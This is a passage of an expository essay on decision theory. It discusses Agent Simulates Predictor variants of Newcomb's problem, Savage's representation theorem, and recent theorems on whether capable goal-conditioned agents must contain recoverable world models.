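Good probabilities are also not enough to determine good counterfactuals. Gary Drescher raised this objection to an earlier proposal for assigning probabilities to logical statements, suggesting that an agent could get into trouble even with coherent probabilities. One example is the agent that takes the 5 because it was sure it would.

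The agent must also decide *when* to consult its beliefs. In some problems, thinking for as long as possible before acting makes the result worse, even though an inductor's probabilities improve with time.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor understands how the agent makes decisions but can't simulate it in detail. The agent has more computing power and can simulate the predictor. After doing so, it knows whether the opaque box is full and no longer treats the prediction as depending on its choice, so it takes both boxes to get an extra 1,000. The predictor can work this out without a simulation, and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets 1,000, while a less powerful agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received 1,000,000.

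*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise for agents that search for proofs. One side can search further but uses the axioms of PA, while the other uses the stronger axioms of ZFC, the standard system of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. In both cases, the agent asks about the best payoffs first.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
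| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a limit | all PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a limit |
| Agent takes | one box | both boxes |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can't carry out the predictor's search, but it can prove that the search gives the right answer. A proof in PA can trace the agent's program step by step to the end, and ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true. So ZFC has a short proof that the predictor expects one box exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent finds no proof that any action yields 1,001,000, then finds a proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000.

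The second case goes as follows:

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. PA can verify this by following the predictor's search, so it proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The agent finds this proof first and takes both.
2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. PA can verify this too. It proves that taking both boxes yields 1,000, and proves nothing better about either action. The agent again takes both.
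3. ZFC has a short proof of steps 1 and 2, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

The result doesn't depend on the limit. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives one side a halting oracle for ZFC and the other side weaker axioms but a more powerful oracle. The more powerful oracle can also use every true statement of a certain kind, such as "PA is consistent". The agent again takes one box if it has the stronger axioms and both boxes if it has the more powerful oracle.

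Some people think taking both boxes is correct here. A commenter on the first post points out that the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so the agent has no assurance that the predictor is reliable. The same commenter is still uneasy, because the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing and can't prove that it would yield the million. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the usual arguments on both sides are incomplete without an account of how the predictor makes its prediction, and that considering this supports a form of causal decision theory.

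A defender of the agent can also object that the problem is unfair because it rewards a way of thinking and not just an action. Two agents that both take one box could get different payoffs if the predictor can follow the reasoning of only one of them. But real predictors often have this limitation. Someone who knows a colleague well may predict the colleague's decision from general habits without being able to reproduce all the reasoning behind it.

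The agent might escape if it could prove in advance that using a very long proof leads to only 1,000. It would then have a reason to act on a short argument and ignore what the simulation showed. Slepnev, who gave an early formal version of the problem, wanted a decision theory that would do this automatically, but his agent can't respond to such a proof by changing how it decides.

LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists later work on the problem, including Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. In policy selection, the agent uses its early beliefs to choose a rule for responding to anything it later works out. If it chooses before it has simulated the predictor, it can see that the box is full when its rule is to take one box, and then keep to that rule after it learns the prediction. The designer has to make the agent choose late enough to know enough about the problem,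 but before it knows the prediction.

A similar difficulty arises when both players want something. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game devised by Slepnev between a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who knows about the simulation can write 9. The agent foresees this, so its best choice is to write 1.

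An agent that chose its policy before running the simulation could decide to write 9 whatever the human did. A human who foresaw that would have to write 1. But if both players commit to 9, neither gets anything.

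## Whether capable agents end up with a world model anyway

An agent that searches for proofs, compares worst cases or follows tested advice doesn't have to look up the probability of an outcome. A sceptic can reply that this hardly matters, because a sensible agent's choices may match those of some agent that does use probabilities, or its program may contain the same information in another form. Savage's 1954 representation theorem supports the first claim, and a theorem from 2025 supports the second.

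### Savage's theorem

In Savage's theory, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. The main axioms about an agent's preferences between acts are:

- Ordering: the agent ranks all acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- Sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome doesn't change which act the agent prefers.
- Stable tastes: an agent that prefers one outcome to another does so in every state.
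- Stable bets: which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet these axioms and some technical conditions, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, given some probability distribution over the states and some utility scale. The preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and they determine the utility scale apart from its unit and zero point. An observer can find the probabilities by offering bets. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls that the agent considers equally likely to be drawn. The agent would rather bet on rain than on drawing one of 30 marked balls, but it would choose the urn if 31 were marked. It then acts as if the probability of rain is between 0.30 and 0.31.

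Each theory that does without such probabilities gives up part of this. Maximin breaks the sure-thing principle. Let act f yield 0, 9 and 10 in three states, and let g yield 4, 4 and 10. Maximin prefers g, but if the shared 10 is changed to 0 in both acts, both have a worst case of 0 and maximin is indifferent. Maxmin expected utility can break the principle too. Minimax regret gives up a fixed ordering, because adding an option can reverse its preference between two others. Proof-searching agents, case-based agents and BRIAs evaluate only the options available to them instead of ranking all acts, and a proof-searching agent may fail to find a utility for some of those options.

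When the axioms do hold, an observer can describe the agent as if it maximised expected utility, but the theorem doesn't establish that the agent calculates anything. A program that looked up its preferences in an enormous list would satisfy the axioms if the list did. The probabilities in the observer's description don't have to be accurate either. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that an observer may be able to attribute beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, which takes no knowledge of the world. Nor does breaking the axioms show that an agent lacks a world model, since it could run a perfect simulation of the world and then choose by maximin.

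### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve instead of what it prefers. Their environment has a finite number of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, there is a fixed probability that the next state is s′. They define a world model as a table that gives each of these probabilities to within some margin of error.

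Their agent is goal-conditioned, which means that it receives a goal and chooses each action in light of that goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and turning on the dishwasher in the next step. It can also offer a choice between several sequences. Two numbers describe the agent's competence:

- The goal depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in any sequence for which the agent's competence is guaranteed.
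- The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance that any policy could achieve.

For example, if the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every p, with an error of at most

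√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| p | n | δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.99 must have learned a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. But when an event has a probability of 0.01, the model's error can be twice that, so a competent agent can know almost nothing about rare events.

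The proof gives a procedure for finding the estimates. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's attempt to open a certain door succeeds, and the true probability is 0.3. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left at the start, then try the door 25 times and succeed at most k times.
- Turn right at the start, then try the door 25 times and succeed more than k times.

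The robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing, and an optimal robot pursues the more likely one. The chance of at most 6 successes is 34 per cent, so the robot turns right when k is 6. The chance of at most 7 is 51 per cent, so it turns left when k is 7. The observer therefore estimates p as 7/25, or 0.28. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch when k is 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.24 and 0.32.

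Twenty-five attempts correspond to a goal depth of 51. With binary search, the observer needs about five questions for each probability, or about 10,000 for all transitions in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent only needs to be competent at goals of this kind, not at every goal of that depth.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world of that size. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and measured the average error of the recovered probabilities:

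| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, yet the procedure still worked fairly well. The error levels off at greater depths, presumably because the procedure recovers the agent's own imperfect beliefs. But these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned from their training steps. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

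### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues consider an optimal myopic agent, which is perfect at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. They prove that its policy places no limits on any individual transition probability.

Suppose such an agent always takes the left-hand door when asked to be in the kitchen at the next step. Then the left door is at least as likely to lead there as the right one. But both doors might lead there 1 per cent of the time, or both 99 per cent. Going left is optimal in either case, so the agent doesn't need to know which is true.

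Richens and colleagues don't apply this result to theories of choice without probabilities, but their definitions suggest how it would apply. BRIAs appear to be myopic in this sense, since they consider only the reward in the current round. Case-based agents, and agents that apply maximin or minimax regret to a single choice, also appear to be myopic. The theorem gives no reason to think that any of these agents must contain hidden transition probabilities. Proof-searching agents usually face a single choice too, but they start with the source code of their world, which is a complete world model, though not a probabilistic one.

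Q-learners look further ahead, but an ordinary Q-learner pursues only one reward function, so it isn't competent at a wide range of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study this kind of agent, partly because they find the goals in the original theorem unnatural. They ask how much an observer learns about a fully observed environment from a deterministic policy that is optimal for one reward function. If the observer initially considers all environments equally likely, the answer is exactly

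number of states × log₂(number of actions) bits

Each possible policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments, so learning which policy is optimal rules out every environment outside its share. With 20 states and 5 actions, this provides about 46 bits of information, the most such a policy could provide, because it only lists one of the 5 actions for each state. The full table of transition probabilities contains 1,900 independent numbers, so 46 bits reveals very little about most of them.

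### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin to answer every either-or goal could achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With p at 0.5, 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0, the largest error is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 in the original theorem.

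Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. An either-or goal that counts successes in any order covers millions of possible sequences. The simpler goals compare just two sequences, such as one success against several failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.240). From these two preferences alone, one can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

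Surprisingly, the result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. As Cifuentes explains, the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can satisfy them by moving at random until it happens to have made enough attempts, because delay isn't penalized. It has to make only one informed decision, at the start, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. The conclusion might fail if the goals were about what the agent observes, or if delay were penalized. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, all policies do equally well at goals about observations, so we can't learn anything about the world from an optimal policy.

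*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids goals about hidden states by having the agent bet on future observations, and requires it to do well only on average. An even bet on an event reveals only whether the agent treats it as more likely than not, so it can't distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. An observer can instead ask the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering each of ten lotteries, with known chances of winning of 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. If the event has a probability of 0.72, an optimal agent prefers betting on it to seven of the ten lotteries, and the observer estimates 0.7.

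This is nearly the method that Savage's theorem suggests for measuring beliefs, except that Nayebi's agent has to win its bets about as often as possible, so the numbers describe the world as well as the agent. Nayebi also proves that an agent must remember any difference between two histories that reverses a confident bet, or it will lose one of the bets too often. But the proofs cover only differences that the bets test. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a similarly limited result, that agents that follow instructions in ordinary language must have predictive models of part of the world.

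### Agents that are good at only some goals

Real agents are usually good at some tasks and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the original theorem for relying on one failure rate for all goals up to a given depth. They consider agents that don't randomise and that act only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent isn't optimal, its failure rate will exceed any bound below 1 once the goals are deep enough.

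This weakens the suggestion that an observer can get an arbitrarily accurate model from a mediocre agent by using deeper and deeper goals, because the agent's failure rate may rise with depth. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to a fixed depth. Agents with memory might do better, since an agent without memory loses track of how far it has got through a long sequence.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at transitions that passed their check, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The check needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can confirm what an agent knows about a familiar part of the world but can't reveal facts the observer doesn't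 already have.

They also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. Someone who saw only the behaviour, and not how often it succeeded, might accept this model as the agent's view of the world. Savage's "as if" has the same limitation, because an observer can find beliefs that fit the agent's choices whether or not those beliefs are true.

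### Worlds that predict the agent

Richens and colleagues assume that each transition probability stays the same over time and depends only on the current state and action. They don't discuss predictors, but this assumption rules out many of them. For example, a predictor might fill the opaque box with the same probability that the agent has of taking one box. The chance of finding money after taking one box then depends on the agent's whole policy, so an observer has no fixed probability to recover.

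A predictor that foresees each actual choice with 99 per cent accuracy fits better, as long as the state description leaves out the box's contents. Taking one box then leads to the million 99 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for taking both. Causal and evidential agents can agree on these frequencies and still disagree about what to do.

The definition of competence already favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the goal is to get the million, an agent that takes both boxes succeeds 1 per cent of the time when it could have succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so its failure rate is about 0.99. A causal theorist would still say that this agent chose correctly, so the theorem can't settle the problem.

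The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other. An observer can't ask an agent to press a fatal button 25 times, so they can't use the procedure to learn what the agent knows about irreversible actions. The environment must also be separate from the agent, as the video game is from its player in *Embedded Agency*. An agent that is part of its environment is too small to store the full table of transition probabilities, so it can be competent only at a limited set of goals or in a world described more coarsely.

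### An encoded model and one the agent can query

An encoded model is information about the world that someone could work out from the agent's policy. A queryable model is one that the agent can use to predict what would follow from an action, and so to choose what to do. Richens and colleagues prove that capable agents have an encoded model. They say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model for planning or anything else. Their paper's title in the conference proceedings was *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer than "need" to what the theorem establishes.

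The phrase "world model" covers both meanings and several others. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use it for learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. Zhu separates a policy, which predicts an action from the situation and the task, from a forward model, which predicts what will follow from an action. If the robot is asked to get to the kitchen, its policy returns "go left". To find out from the policy how likely the left door is to lead there, someone has to give it a series of artificial goals and compare its answers.

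An agent could in principle run the extraction procedure on its own policy. It would then have a model it could query, using about five questions for each probability. But it would need an additional program to run the procedure, and the theorem doesn't imply that a capable agent has one.

Researchers can sometimes find out whether an agent uses a world model by looking inside the agent. They identify the part of its neural network that seems to represent the state of the world, change it, and check whether the agent acts as though the world had changed. This provides evidence about how the agent chooses that its policy alone can't provide.

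Even a complete and queryable table of transition probabilities is not enough to answer some counterfactual questions. Nayebi proves that the table determines how likely an outcome is after each action, but not, in general, what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two buttons each win half the time. In one world, a hidden coin decides whether both buttons win or both lose. In another, the coin decides which of them wins. The table is the same for both worlds, and it is all the agent needs to decide which button to press next. But if the agent presses the left button and loses, the right button would also have lost in the first world and would have won in the second.
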